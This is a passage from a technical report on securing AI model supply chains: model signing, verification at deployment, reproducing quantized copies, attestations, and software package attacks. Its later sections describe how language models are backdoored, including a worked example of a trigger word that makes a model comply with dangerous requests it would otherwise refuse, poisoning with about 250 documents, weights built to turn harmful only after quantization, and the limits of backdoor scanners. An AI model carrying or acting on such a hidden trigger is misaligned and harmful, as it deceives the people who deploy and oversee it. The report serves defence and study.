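The drop in the last column is puzzling because the attack doesn't alter the weights, so verifying them should make no difference. The researchers attribute values below 100% to differences in how programs display and filter the output, but that doesn't explain why signing would add to those differences. The drop therefore doesn't show that partial signing stops a fifth of such attacks.

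The attack had little effect on accuracy on most tests. On SST-2, a standard test of recognizing opinions in text, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.8%. The attack also increased response time by less than half a percent, so ordinary performance checks would not reveal it.

The secret key makes the attack less realistic than these figures suggest. The developer doesn't publish the key, so someone has to supply it on the computer where the wrapper runs, for example as an environment variable. An attacker who can do that may have easier ways to attack it. Versions of the attack that needed only one altered file also worked but were easier to spot.

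Signing the wrapper and settings along with the weights protects only against someone who alters another publisher's release. If a developer writes a malicious wrapper and signs the whole release under their own name, the release will pass verification unless the user's policy excludes that signer.

Users can detect a partial signature by comparing the manifest with the files the program will load. Any template, settings file or script that isn't in the manifest needs the manual checks for unsigned files. A wrapper from another source, such as a GitHub repository, needs its own signature or a pinned commit.

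### Checking signatures on servers

OpenSSF recommends verifying a model whenever someone uploads it to a hub, selects it for an application, or uses it to make another model. On a company's servers, software should verify models automatically, because people forget manual checks and a company may start the same model hundreds of times a day.

The right place to check a signature depends on how the model is delivered. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Georgii Kliukovkin, July 2026) examines this for KServe, an open-source system for running models on Kubernetes. Kubernetes can block a program from starting if its container image lacks a valid signature. But KServe usually downloads the weights separately, after Kubernetes has approved the program. At approval, Kubernetes has only an address for the weights, such as `hf://author/model`, and the files there could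 change before KServe downloads them.

Kliukovkin therefore proposes that the storage initializer, the part of KServe that downloads the files, check them against an expected digest, an OMS signature, or both before the model server starts. In July 2026 the KServe community was still reviewing this proposal. Sigstore's model-validation-operator can already add a signature check to selected programs, but it works on files that are already on the server and has no information about how KServe downloaded them.

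The check costs almost nothing if the software hashes each file while downloading it. Kliukovkin measured the following median times:

| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hashing during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hashing after the download | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing the 140 GB model after the download added almost 20 minutes, or 53%. Most of that time was spent rereading the files, which took about 18 minutes because the test machine's disk was limited to about 130 MB per second. The delay would be far shorter with a fast disk. Hashing during the download is still the better design, though a program that fetches several parts of a file at once has to put them in order first, because SHA-256 processes a file from beginning to end. The measurements don't include checking the signature, which takes the same time for a model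 of any size.

A company can also pack the model into a container image, which Kubernetes can identify by its digest before starting anything. Kliukovkin, who wrote KServe's code for this, found that the first start with a 140 GB model took 76 minutes, compared with 39 for an ordinary download. Later starts on the same server took under 12 seconds, while the ordinary method downloaded everything again. Kubernetes tools still need extra configuration to check images that contain models. Whoever packs the image signs it, so that person has to verify the publisher's signature first.

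The proposal has two settings for a failed check. With `enforce`, the model server doesn't start. With `warn`, it starts and the operator gets a message. Kliukovkin regards `warn` as a temporary aid for companies that are introducing signatures, and says it offers no protection. Under `enforce`, the server also has to stay off if the signature is missing or the verification tool crashes. Otherwise an attacker could get past the check by deleting the signature. The drawback of `enforce` is that anyone who can damage the stored files can keep the service from starting.

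Even with `enforce`, the model server could load files that were changed after verification. KServe would verify the files once and put them in a folder that other programs in the same group of containers may be able to change. If only the model server restarts, it reads the folder again without a new check. Kliukovkin's design gives the server read-only access, but the operator still has to control what else runs in that group of containers.

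### Old versions and stolen accounts

An old release with a known flaw still passes every check, because its signature stays valid after the publisher fixes the flaw. An attacker who controls a mirror can serve that release, or a different, weaker model by the same publisher.

Kliukovkin's proposal would compare the model's name and, where possible, its version with those in the signed statement. This helps only if the publisher filled them in carefully. In the `demo` example, the name was just the folder's name. A safer method is to record the root digest of the version the company has approved and accept no other digest until someone reviews an update.

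Recording the root digest also helps customers detect whether a publisher has given them different models. A publisher can sign two models and send each to a different customer. Both customers' checks would pass, because each check looks only for the Sigstore log entry for the model that customer received. The customers would find out if they compared root digests or if someone noticed the second entry in the log. Google writes that the log rules out such "split-view" attacks, so that every user gets the same model, but the log only shows everyone the same entries.

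The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, handles old versions much as Debian does, using a signed list of current files with an expiry date. Kliukovkin's proposal mentions the framework but does not solve the problem of old versions, and OMS has no such list.

Withdrawing a signature after a theft is also difficult, and how to do it depends on the type of key:

- **Keyless signing.** The certificate has already expired, so there is nothing left to revoke, but the log shows when each signature was made. If someone controlled the publisher's account from March 3 to March 5, the publisher can tell users to reject signatures from those days and keep the earlier ones.
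- **Bare key.** A thief can put any date on a signature. Unless the publisher has some independent record of the time, users have to stop trusting the key altogether, and the publisher has to sign every model again.
- **Organization's certificate.** The organization can revoke one team's certificate and leave the others alone. This works only if the user's software checks the list of revoked certificates.

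In each case, users have to learn about the theft. A company should decide in advance who will follow the publishers' security notices and how to block a digest on all its servers.

### Who signs models today

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes on NGC since March 2025. Users can see a badge on the model's page and download the signature separately. IBM offers signatures for Granite and described this as a way to get feedback from users who care about security.

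Google's Kaggle is at an earlier stage. The OpenSSF case study says at one point that the developers integrated OMS into Kaggle, but elsewhere calls the work an experiment and a prototype. *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) also said in July 2025 that Google was prototyping it. Model authors would upload models as before, and the hub would sign them automatically. According to the case study, users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from a "spoofed account". They would still have to check which account signed it, though, because the Privacy Filter impostor would have received an automatic signature too.

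Sigstore built its library so that hubs such as Hugging Face could check signatures during upload, but there is no public sign that Hugging Face has adopted OMS. Publishers can still put a `model.sig` file in a repository, and users can verify it themselves. Hugging Face also supports signed Git commits. A commit signature covers every file in that version of the repository, including large files, because Git records their digests. To verify the signature, the user has to download the repository with Git and check the commit against the author's key, which few people who load models through a library do.

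Official guidance supports signing in general terms. In April 2024 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries advised organizations to use digital signatures and checksums to confirm the origin and integrity of an AI system's parts. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to protect them, where appropriate, against manipulated data and models, but it doesn't prescribe signatures. CoSAI's guidance recommends OMS by name, but it comes from industry and isn't binding.

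### Models without a signature

Most models a user wants will have no signature, and refusing them all isn't practical. The user should start from the publisher's official site and follow its link to the hub. Doing so would have led people to OpenAI's real Privacy Filter. The user should then pin a commit, download it, and record the digest of every file. If the publisher lists digests on another site, or a colleague downloaded the same commit months ago, the user can compare the recorded digests with the publisher's list or the colleague's copy.

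After checking the format, code and templates, a company can sign the files with its own key. Its servers then need to accept only that key, whoever made the model. Pearcy points out that a signature can show the deployed model is identical to the one the company scanned. The company's signature doesn't show who made the files or whether someone altered them before the review, so the company should keep the record of their origin with them.

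## Linking quantized and fine-tuned copies to the signed original

A developer's signature covers the files the developer released, but many users never load those files. Developers typically release language models in full precision, usually with 16 bits per weight, and other people then make smaller copies that fit on an ordinary computer. According to Fogel and colleagues, about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face offered GGUF files in April 2026, and GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of the quantized models there. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, so a quantized file has a different digest from the original, and the developer's `model.sig` does not cover it.

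In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) tested whether an outsider can link a quantized copy to its signed original by repeating the quantization. The October 2026 preprint has not yet been peer-reviewed, but they have released their data and code.

### Quantizing four weights

Suppose a tensor contains the weights 0.70, −0.28, 0.11 and 0.42. At 16 bits each, they take 64 bits. A simple 4-bit method stores one shared scale, here 0.1, and replaces each weight with a whole number from −8 to 7:

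| Original weight | Stored code | Code × scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.7 |
| −0.28 | −3 | −0.3 |
| 0.11 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.42 | 4 | 0.4 |

The four codes take 16 bits and the scale another 16, which halves the size. Real formats share a scale among more weights. In a block of 32, a 16-bit scale adds only half a bit per weight. When the model runs, the program multiplies each code by the scale and gets weights that differ slightly from the originals.

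Two honest quantizers (the people or groups who make the copies) can produce different files from the same weights because they may use different scales. For many popular GGUF types, such as Q4_K_M, the software tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest total error. In this example, 0.1004 is slightly better than 0.1 because it lowers the sum of the squared errors from 0.00090 to 0.00089. A quantizer can also use an importance matrix, a file of statistics that shows which weights matter most when the model processes sample text. If the second weight mattered far more than the others, a scale near 0.093 would suit it better, since −3 × 0.093 is almost exactly −0.28.

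A dishonest quantizer could change the last code from 4 to 5, making the weight 0.5. The file would still be valid, and the quantizer could sign it. That signature would prove who made the copy and that nobody had changed it since, but not that its codes came from the developer's weights. To find the altered code, someone has to quantize the original again and compare the results.

### The precedent in software

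Software has a similar gap between the source code that people can read and the compiled program they run. The reproducible-builds movement closes it by having independent people compile the same source and check that the result exactly matches the published program. This can expose a change made during the build, like the one in the SolarWinds attack.

Making this practical took about a decade. Liu and Tsai report that over 96% of the packages in Debian's "bookworm" release now pass a test that builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions. Many of the original differences between builds came from details such as timestamps and folder names, which developers could remove. Debian records the rest of the build environment in `.buildinfo` files so that others can recreate it.

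Removing incidental details isn't enough to make quantized copies of a model match. When Liu and Tsai quantized the same weights on two kinds of computer, the two files had identical settings and other metadata, but some of the weights differed.

### The survey of 198 repositories

Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and dropped two that had no GGUF weight file. For each of the remaining 198, they read the model card and the header of one file. A repository passed if it provided the full-precision weights and any importance matrix, and recorded the version of the quantizing program and the environment it was built in. That environment includes the compiler, the processor type and the arithmetic settings.

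None of the 198 repositories passed, but 148 (74.7%) lacked only the record of the version and environment. Their weights were available either in the repository itself or in the repository of the model listed as its source. The figure of 148 is an upper limit, because the source listed for a fine-tuned model may be the model before fine-tuning. If the full-precision GGUF file had to be in the same repository, the number fell to 111.

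On 19 model cards, the publisher named the llama.cpp release used to make the files. No card included the compiler, the processor type or the arithmetic setting that later turned out to matter. Sixty cards mentioned particular hardware, but only for running the model.

The zero reflects only what publishers disclose, so it doesn't show how many files can be reproduced. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so publishers can record it only elsewhere, such as in the model card. A verifier can also guess the environment and confirm the guess if the digest matches. Liu and Tsai did this successfully for three of the 198 files but didn't attempt most of the others, so the number of reproducible files is unknown.

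### Rebuilding eight files

For a closer test, they chose four repositories from an account named bartowski, which discloses more than most publishers. Each offered a full-precision file and an importance matrix, and named the llama.cpp release. The researchers tried to rebuild two files from each, one with about 4 bits per weight (Q4_K_M) and one with about 8 (Q8_0). The table shows how many tensors matched bit for bit:

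| Model and type | Tensors | x86, from the model card alone | x86, with the missing settings | ARM, with the missing settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
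| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

The information on the card was enough to match only one of the eight files. With the missing settings added, seven matched completely on x86, the usual processor type in PCs and servers, and five matched on ARM, the type in recent Macs.

One missing setting was the recipe, which specifies the number type of each tensor. A name like Q4_K_M stands for a standard mix of types, but the publisher had changed that mix for the Qwen3.5 models to keep some tensors at higher precision. The file's header lists the actual types, so a verifier can copy them. Liu and Tsai checked all 23 quantized versions of the smallest model, and each matched with the publisher's recipe but not with the standard one.

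The other setting controls how the program rounds. For the newer models, it made no difference on x86 but was essential for Q4_K_M files on ARM.

The two near misses on ARM are harmless. Each has one tensor with blocks of zeros, which the two processor types store as different codes that both mean zero. The 7B Q4_K_M file is a real failure. Its publisher used an older release of llama.cpp, which adapts the program to the exact processor of the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations without finding the right one.

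In one test, an importance matrix recomputed from the same sample text differed slightly from the original in all 186 entries, typically by about 0.005%. Using the new matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized model. A publisher therefore has to supply the matrix itself, not just a description of how to make it.

These comparisons cover only the tensors. The quantizing program writes the importance matrix's local file path into the metadata, so the digests of two complete files can differ even when every weight matches. A user still has to check the chat template separately.

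### Why honest copies differ

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.25 × 1.25 − 1.56. The exact product is 1.5625. If the computer rounds this to 1.56 before subtracting, the result is 0. If it does both operations in one step and rounds only at the end, the result is 0.0025.

Real processors keep more digits, but they can also either combine the two operations, which programmers call floating-point contraction, or keep them separate. When compiled for ARM, llama.cpp combines them by default, while the basic x86 version does not. When two scales are almost equally good, as 0.1 and 0.1004 were in the example, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the program picks, and that can change some of the codes.

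Liu and Tsai quantized a model with 1.5 billion weights on an Apple M4 and on an x86 Linux machine. The default builds produced matching files for only one of the four quantization types they tried, Q8_0, which doesn't search for a scale. When they compiled the program with floating-point contraction turned off (`-ffp-contract=off`), all four types matched. The developer of ggufpacker, a tool for making reproducible GGUF files, had already identified contraction as the cause and reported the same fix.

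In a test of one model and one type, turning contraction off barely affected quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, which is within the margin of error. In September 2026, a proposal to turn contraction off by default in llama.cpp was still undecided.

A verifier that accepts small differences instead of requiring an exact match can miss tampering. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, an attacker could change about two million randomly chosen codes by one step each without exceeding the variation between honest copies. A targeted attack needs far fewer changes. By slightly changing the numbers for a single vocabulary entry, the researchers made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change. The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

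Checking only a random sample has a similar weakness. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million groups of 256. If an attacker altered 100 of these groups, a verifier would need to recompute about 810,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the attacker altered only one group, the verifier would need to recompute 95% of all the groups for the same chance.

### A manifest for quantization

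Liu and Tsai propose that the quantizer sign a manifest of everything that went into the copy. An OMS manifest lists the files in a release, but this one would also let others make the quantized file again:

| Entry | Why a verifier needs it |
|---|---|
| Digest of the full-precision weights | to start from the same numbers |
| Recipe | because the type's name doesn't give the type of every tensor |
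| Digest of the importance matrix | because recomputing the matrix gives a different one |
| Vocabulary, chat template and other metadata | because these also go into the finished file |
| llama.cpp release, compiler, processor type and contraction setting | because they affect rounding |

Independent rebuilders would repeat the quantization and publish signed results in a transparency log. Other users could then rely on these results without repeating the work. If the settings allow only one output, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false claim.

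A match would show that the quantized file follows from the inputs in the manifest, but not that those inputs can be trusted. Whoever quantized the model may have chosen a harmful importance matrix or started from weights that differ from the developer's. For one repository, Liu and Tsai also repeated the earlier conversion of the developer's safetensors files to a full-precision GGUF file, and the result matched exactly. Such a check can link the quantized file to the files that the developer signed. A match also gives no protection if someone prepared the original weights to misbehave only after quantization, as Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) did with GGUF in *Mind the Gap*.

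Anyone who can rebuild a quantized file doesn't need the third party's copy. A company with enough memory and disk space can verify the developer's signature, inspect the files, and make its own copy with llama.cpp:

```
python convert_hf_to_gguf.py model --outfile model-full.gguf
llama-quantize model-full.gguf model-Q4_K_M.gguf Q4_K_M
```

A company can quantize the signed original itself and sign the result with its own key. This is the better choice today for a company that needs only a few models, because it doesn't have to wait for quantizers to publish manifests. The quality may be slightly lower than that of a copy made with a good importance matrix.

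### Signed statements instead of a rebuild

Where nobody can repeat the process exactly, the user has to rely on an attestation about how someone made the file.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a standard record for software builds. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) describes the record as tying a file to the identity of the builder, the build instructions and parameters, and the digests of the inputs. For a quantized model, the inputs could include the original weights and the importance matrix. The record can include all the settings that Liu and Tsai found necessary, but SLSA doesn't require them. If a hosted build service writes and signs the record, the user relies mainly on that service, but if the person who quantized the model writes it on a home computer, the user has only that person's claim to rely on.

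A bill of materials is a list of the parts of a product. CycloneDX, a widely used format for software, has a version for machine learning that can list a model's components and datasets. The list's accuracy depends on the honesty and care of whoever wrote it, and without a signature anyone can alter it. C2PA is an industry group best known for signed records of how people made photos and videos. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* points out that anyone can alter even the digests in unsigned files that use version 2.3 of SPDX, a format similar to CycloneDX, and suggests protecting these lists with C2PA signatures.

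*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed statements from the training data to each answer the model gives. It is an individual's draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards and has not adopted the draft. Each statement contains the digest of the one before. The statement for quantization includes the digests of the original, the quantized copy and the quantizing program, along with the size of the rounding errors in each layer. Users should reject a copy whose errors are unusually large.

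Anyone with both files can recompute these errors without trusting the quantizer, but this check would miss a careful attack. In the four-weight example, changing the last code from 4 to 5 raises that weight's error from 0.02 to 0.08. If another block in the same layer has a scale of 0.2, normal rounding there can be off by as much as 0.1, so the largest error in the layer wouldn't reveal the change. The program's digest identifies the program, but someone with a different computer can't learn from it how to build an equivalent one.

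Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the computer and sign a statement about which program ran and on what data. A user could use such a statement to check that an approved quantizing program made the quantized file from the signed weights, even if running the program again would give different bytes. Liu and Tsai see this as a fallback for methods that run on GPUs and may be hard to repeat exactly. The user has to trust the maker of the processor and whoever approved the program, and the statement itself still needs checking. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), another individual IETF draft, proposes signed receipts for a model's answers and treats each receipt as evidence that a verifier still has to assess.

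| Statement | What it ties together | Whose word the user relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Quantizer's signature | the file and the quantizer's identity | the quantizer's |
| SLSA provenance | the file, its inputs and the build process | the build service's, or the quantizer's if there was none |
| Bill of materials | the model and its listed components | the author's |
| Sharif's quantization statement | the original, the copy, the program and the rounding errors | the quantizer's, except for what the user recomputes |
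| Hardware-backed statement | the program, its inputs and its output | the processor maker's and that of whoever approved the program |
| Manifest with independent rebuilds | all inputs and the exact output | that of at least one honest rebuilder |

### Fine-tuned and merged models

Fine-tuning trains an existing model on new data. To repeat it exactly, a verifier would need the original model, the data in the same order, every training setting, the same starting point for random choices, and software and hardware that round in the same way. Much of the data may be private. Rounding is also harder to control in fine-tuning than in quantization, which llama.cpp does on an ordinary processor. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that changing the number or type of GPUs, or how many requests they process together, can change a model's answers.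 That study covers running models, but in training small differences can also build up, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

A fine-tuned model usually has to rely on attestations. C2PA recommends listing two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, each with its digest. An auditor can start from this list if either ingredient later proves harmful, but the list doesn't prove that the fine-tuner used only that dataset. C2PA also suggests that developers record intermediate checkpoints, so that users can trace several later versions back to a shared checkpoint.

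Users have much less to take on trust when a fine-tuner publishes an adapter instead of a full set of modified weights. LoRA, the most common method, keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. For a tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter can consist of two tensors with 65,536 numbers in total, compared with almost 16.8 million in the original. The user can check the base model against its developer's signature and the adapter against the fine-tuner's. The adapter can still change the model's behavior, but the user knows which numbers came from whom. If the fine-tuner adds the adapter to the base weights and publishes only the result, the user can no longer check the two separately.

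Merging combines the weights of several models without further training. If the same weight is 0.70 in one model and 0.50 in another, merging them with shares of 60% and 40% gives 0.62. Repeating a merge should be much easier than repeating a training run, provided the publisher names the exact source files, shares, method and software. Rounding could still cause differences. Liu and Tsai didn't test merged models. C2PA has no guidance yet for ensembles, in which several models produce an output together, but a merge leaves only one set of weights, and its publisher could list each source as an ingredient.

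CoSAI wants everyone who changes a model to sign the new version, including people who quantize or fine-tune it. In the second of its three stages of adoption, these signatures also link each model to the ones it came from. CoSAI acknowledges that many chains of signatures will have gaps because someone earlier didn't sign. Suppose a developer signs a model, an unknown person fine-tunes it without signing, and a well-known company quantizes and signs the result. The company's signature can't establish who fine-tuned the model, so a user should treat the fine-tuned weights as coming from an unknown source.

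## Harmful models that load safely and carry a valid signature

A model can pass every check described so far and still do harm. Its weights may be malicious, or someone may have misused the publisher's ability to sign.

### Backdoors in ordinary numbers

A backdoor is a harmful behavior that a model shows only in response to a particular trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes it as an implanted rule that leaves the model's behavior on other inputs unchanged. The trigger is often a phrase, but it can also be a later step such as fine-tuning. A malicious chat template can have a similar effect, but anyone can read the condition in a template, while a backdoor's condition is part of the weights.

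Suppose a tiny model scores each request to decide whether to refuse it. It adds 2 if the request is dangerous, subtracts 3 if it contains the word "harbor", and refuses if the total is above zero. A dangerous request normally scores 2, so the model refuses. If the request also contains "harbor", the score is −1 and the model complies. In a clean version, the weight for "harbor" would be 0 instead of −3.

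A safetensors file stores −3 as the four bytes `00 00 40 C0` and 0 as four zero bytes. Both are valid 32-bit numbers, so the loader accepts either. A format can't exclude the backdoor without excluding numbers that harmless models also need. In a real model, the rule usually involves many weights that also affect other behavior, so nobody can find it by reading the weights one at a time.

If the publisher signs the file with −3 in it, verification ensures that every user gets exactly that number. Repairing the weight would make the check fail.

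### How little poisoned data an attacker needs

The publisher may not know about the backdoor. Language models learn from huge amounts of text on the public web, where an attacker can plant documents that teach a model to react to a trigger. Earlier research assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models would be very hard to attack.

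Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The largest was trained on about 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

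The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents but failed with 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means the text is noticeably damaged. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the attack required 0.1% of that text, an attacker would have to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

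The number of poisoned examples was also the most important factor in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the requests included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

These results show that planting a simple backdoor takes little effort, but not that a dangerous one would reach users. Gibberish is easy to notice, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it during training. In another test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites earlier work by Anthropic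 in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, but Anthropic had not planted those backdoors during the first stage.

### Weights that become harmful when someone quantizes them

In the attack by Egashira and colleagues, quantization triggers the harmful behavior. The simple 4-bit method described earlier, with a scale of 0.1, stores any weight between 0.35 and 0.45 as 4, which becomes 0.4 when the model runs. Suppose a model writes insecure code if two particular weights add up to more than 0.75. The attacker first trains a harmful model in which both weights are 0.39, then lowers each to 0.36. The total falls from 0.78 to 0.72, so the full-precision model no longer writes insecure code. But both weights are still stored as 4, so in the quantized copy they add up to 0.8 and the model writes insecure code.

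For simple formats, an attacker can calculate these ranges exactly, but the popular GGUF types search for the best scale, so a change to one weight can affect the codes of others. Egashira and colleagues therefore estimated narrower ranges, each running from a weight to its rounded value, and froze the weights that largely determine the scales. They then trained the model within these ranges until its full-precision version behaved normally.

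The table shows three separate attacks on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Measure | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, Q4_K_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code without detected security flaws | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

Before quantization, the first attacked model wrote safer code than the original, which could attract users. A single set of weights could also target nine GGUF types at once. At full precision, that model wrote code without detected flaws every time, while its quantized versions did so 11% to 44% of the time.

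The attack can work even when the person who quantizes the model is honest. The attacker signs the full-precision weights, and someone else quantizes them correctly and signs the result. Rebuilding the quantized file, as Liu and Tsai propose, therefore can't expose the attack.

Adding small random changes to the weights before quantizing can disrupt the attack, because some weights then get different codes. For Llama 3.1 8B, changes with a typical size of 0.0001 restored the original level of code security. Qwen2.5 3B needed changes ten times as large, which is large enough to make the Llama model noticeably worse. Nobody has a rule for choosing the right amount in advance. Random changes also prevent others from reproducing the file unless whoever quantizes the model publishes them.

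A simpler precaution is to test the quantized file itself, since users will run that version. This could reveal the insecure code in the table, but would probably miss a backdoor that also needs a secret phrase.

### What backdoor detectors can find

Microsoft has developed a scanner that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger from a model's weights. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner prompts a model with special markers from its chat template, which can make the model repeat parts of those examples. The scanner then cuts the output into short strings and tests which ones act like triggers. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer much more predictable. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact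 phrase, because part of a trigger can often activate the backdoor.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger for most of the six models backdoored to write insecure code. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights. Because the test included only 13 clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as one in five.

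The scanner depends on the model outputting its training examples, which may not happen if the trigger is a subject or a style. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The test covered only the scanner's first step and didn't use Microsoft's special prompts, but the later steps can't rank a trigger that never appears in the model's output.

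*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test with about 800 backdoored models, based on six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. It assumes that the defender has the weights and knows which harmful behavior to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model. Three methods that searched for triggers mathematically found jailbreaks, which are other strings that made the model misbehave, but never found the planted triggers.

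Trying one candidate at a time worked better. For each model, the researchers inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they caused the harmful behavior. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests, but the researchers had added it to the list and inserted every candidate where the trigger belonged. A real defender would have neither advantage. Trying every candidate also quickly becomes impractical for longer phrases, because 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs.

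Some models also misbehaved so easily that the trigger didn't stand out, and for one Qwen model it ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a user could reject such a suspicious model without finding the trigger. They also suggest watching for unusual scores on a test of truthfulness, which some backdoors changed by up to 10%. But they measured those changes against a clean model trained the same way, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have.

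Smaller studies have had mixed results:

- Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger without running the model, in all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models. An attacker who knew the method could train a model to evade it.
- The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) correctly identified four of five backdoored models, but rated all 17 clean ones "suspicious".
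- *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tried a detector called BEAT on a kind of backdoor it wasn't designed for. With false alarms limited to 5%, BEAT caught at most 2% of the inputs that contained a trigger.

A recovered trigger is a good reason to reject a model, but a clean scan is weak evidence that a model from an unknown source is safe. Many current models, such as Kimi K2.7 Code, are also much larger than those in the tests.

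### Signatures from stolen accounts and dishonest publishers

A signature identifies the account or automated job that signed a file, but it doesn't show what the person using it intended. An attacker with an employee's login can sign models in that employee's name. If the account can also change code and start release jobs, the attacker can make the organization's own system sign them. The clearest examples come from software packages, because few model publishers sign their files yet.

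In June 2026, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish malicious versions of at least 32 JavaScript packages. Unit 42 reports that the attacker avoided code review by adding commits outside the repositories' normal history, then started the release workflows. The packages had valid SLSA provenance because Red Hat's pipeline had built them. A policy that also required signed evidence of code review should have rejected them.

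Sometimes the attacker is the legitimate publisher. In November 2024, PyPI investigated the package `aiocpa` and found that its maintainer had added code to steal credentials. A dishonest model publisher could similarly add a backdoor to a model.

### The TanStack attack

TanStack, a group of popular JavaScript libraries, shows how an attacker can get a valid attestation without stealing anyone's password. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious package files under TanStack's name. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. According to SLSA (2026), it had three steps:

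1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code on GitHub. A badly configured workflow ran the attacker's code with the permissions of TanStack's own repository.
2. That code altered a cache of software packages, which the official release workflow later loaded.
3. Code from the cache read the release workflow's login token from memory. The attacker used the token to get a Sigstore certificate and publish directly to npm.

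The attestations were accurate, but users could easily draw the wrong conclusions from them:

| What the attestation said | Was it true? | What a user might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A GitHub-hosted machine ran the build | yes | no attacker's code ran on that machine |
| The build belonged to the repository `TanStack/router` | yes | the package contained only code from that repository |
| The workflow was `release.yml` on the main branch | yes | TanStack's developers meant to release this version |

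Even a strict policy that required this machine type, repository and workflow would have accepted the packages.

Kurmi (2026), whose company StepSecurity says it detected the attack, wrote that the packages had valid attestations at SLSA Build Level 3. The SLSA project says npm's attestations reach only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds separate and signing credentials out of their reach, which would have stopped this attack. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but the attack did break those written requirements. The standard doesn't cover the misconfigured workflow in the attack's first step, so even a Level 3 service can build and attest something its owner never intended.

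Both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed because a test had found a problem, but by then the packages were already on npm. These failures were a clue visible outside the attestations. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. A model publisher whose automated jobs sign releases could use the same kind of alert.

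### How the log helped investigators

Signed records can be useful after an attack, as an earlier case shows. In December 2024, attackers added cryptocurrency-mining code to four versions of a package from Ultralytics, the company behind several YOLO models. According to Socket, a security company, the first two versions came from a build with a poisoned cache and had valid attestations. The attackers uploaded the other two with a stolen access token.

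According to PyPI (2024), the Sigstore log and attestations showed that the first two versions had come through the normal build workflow. Investigators could therefore rule out a stolen token for those versions and focus on the source code and the build. They later found the poisoned cache.

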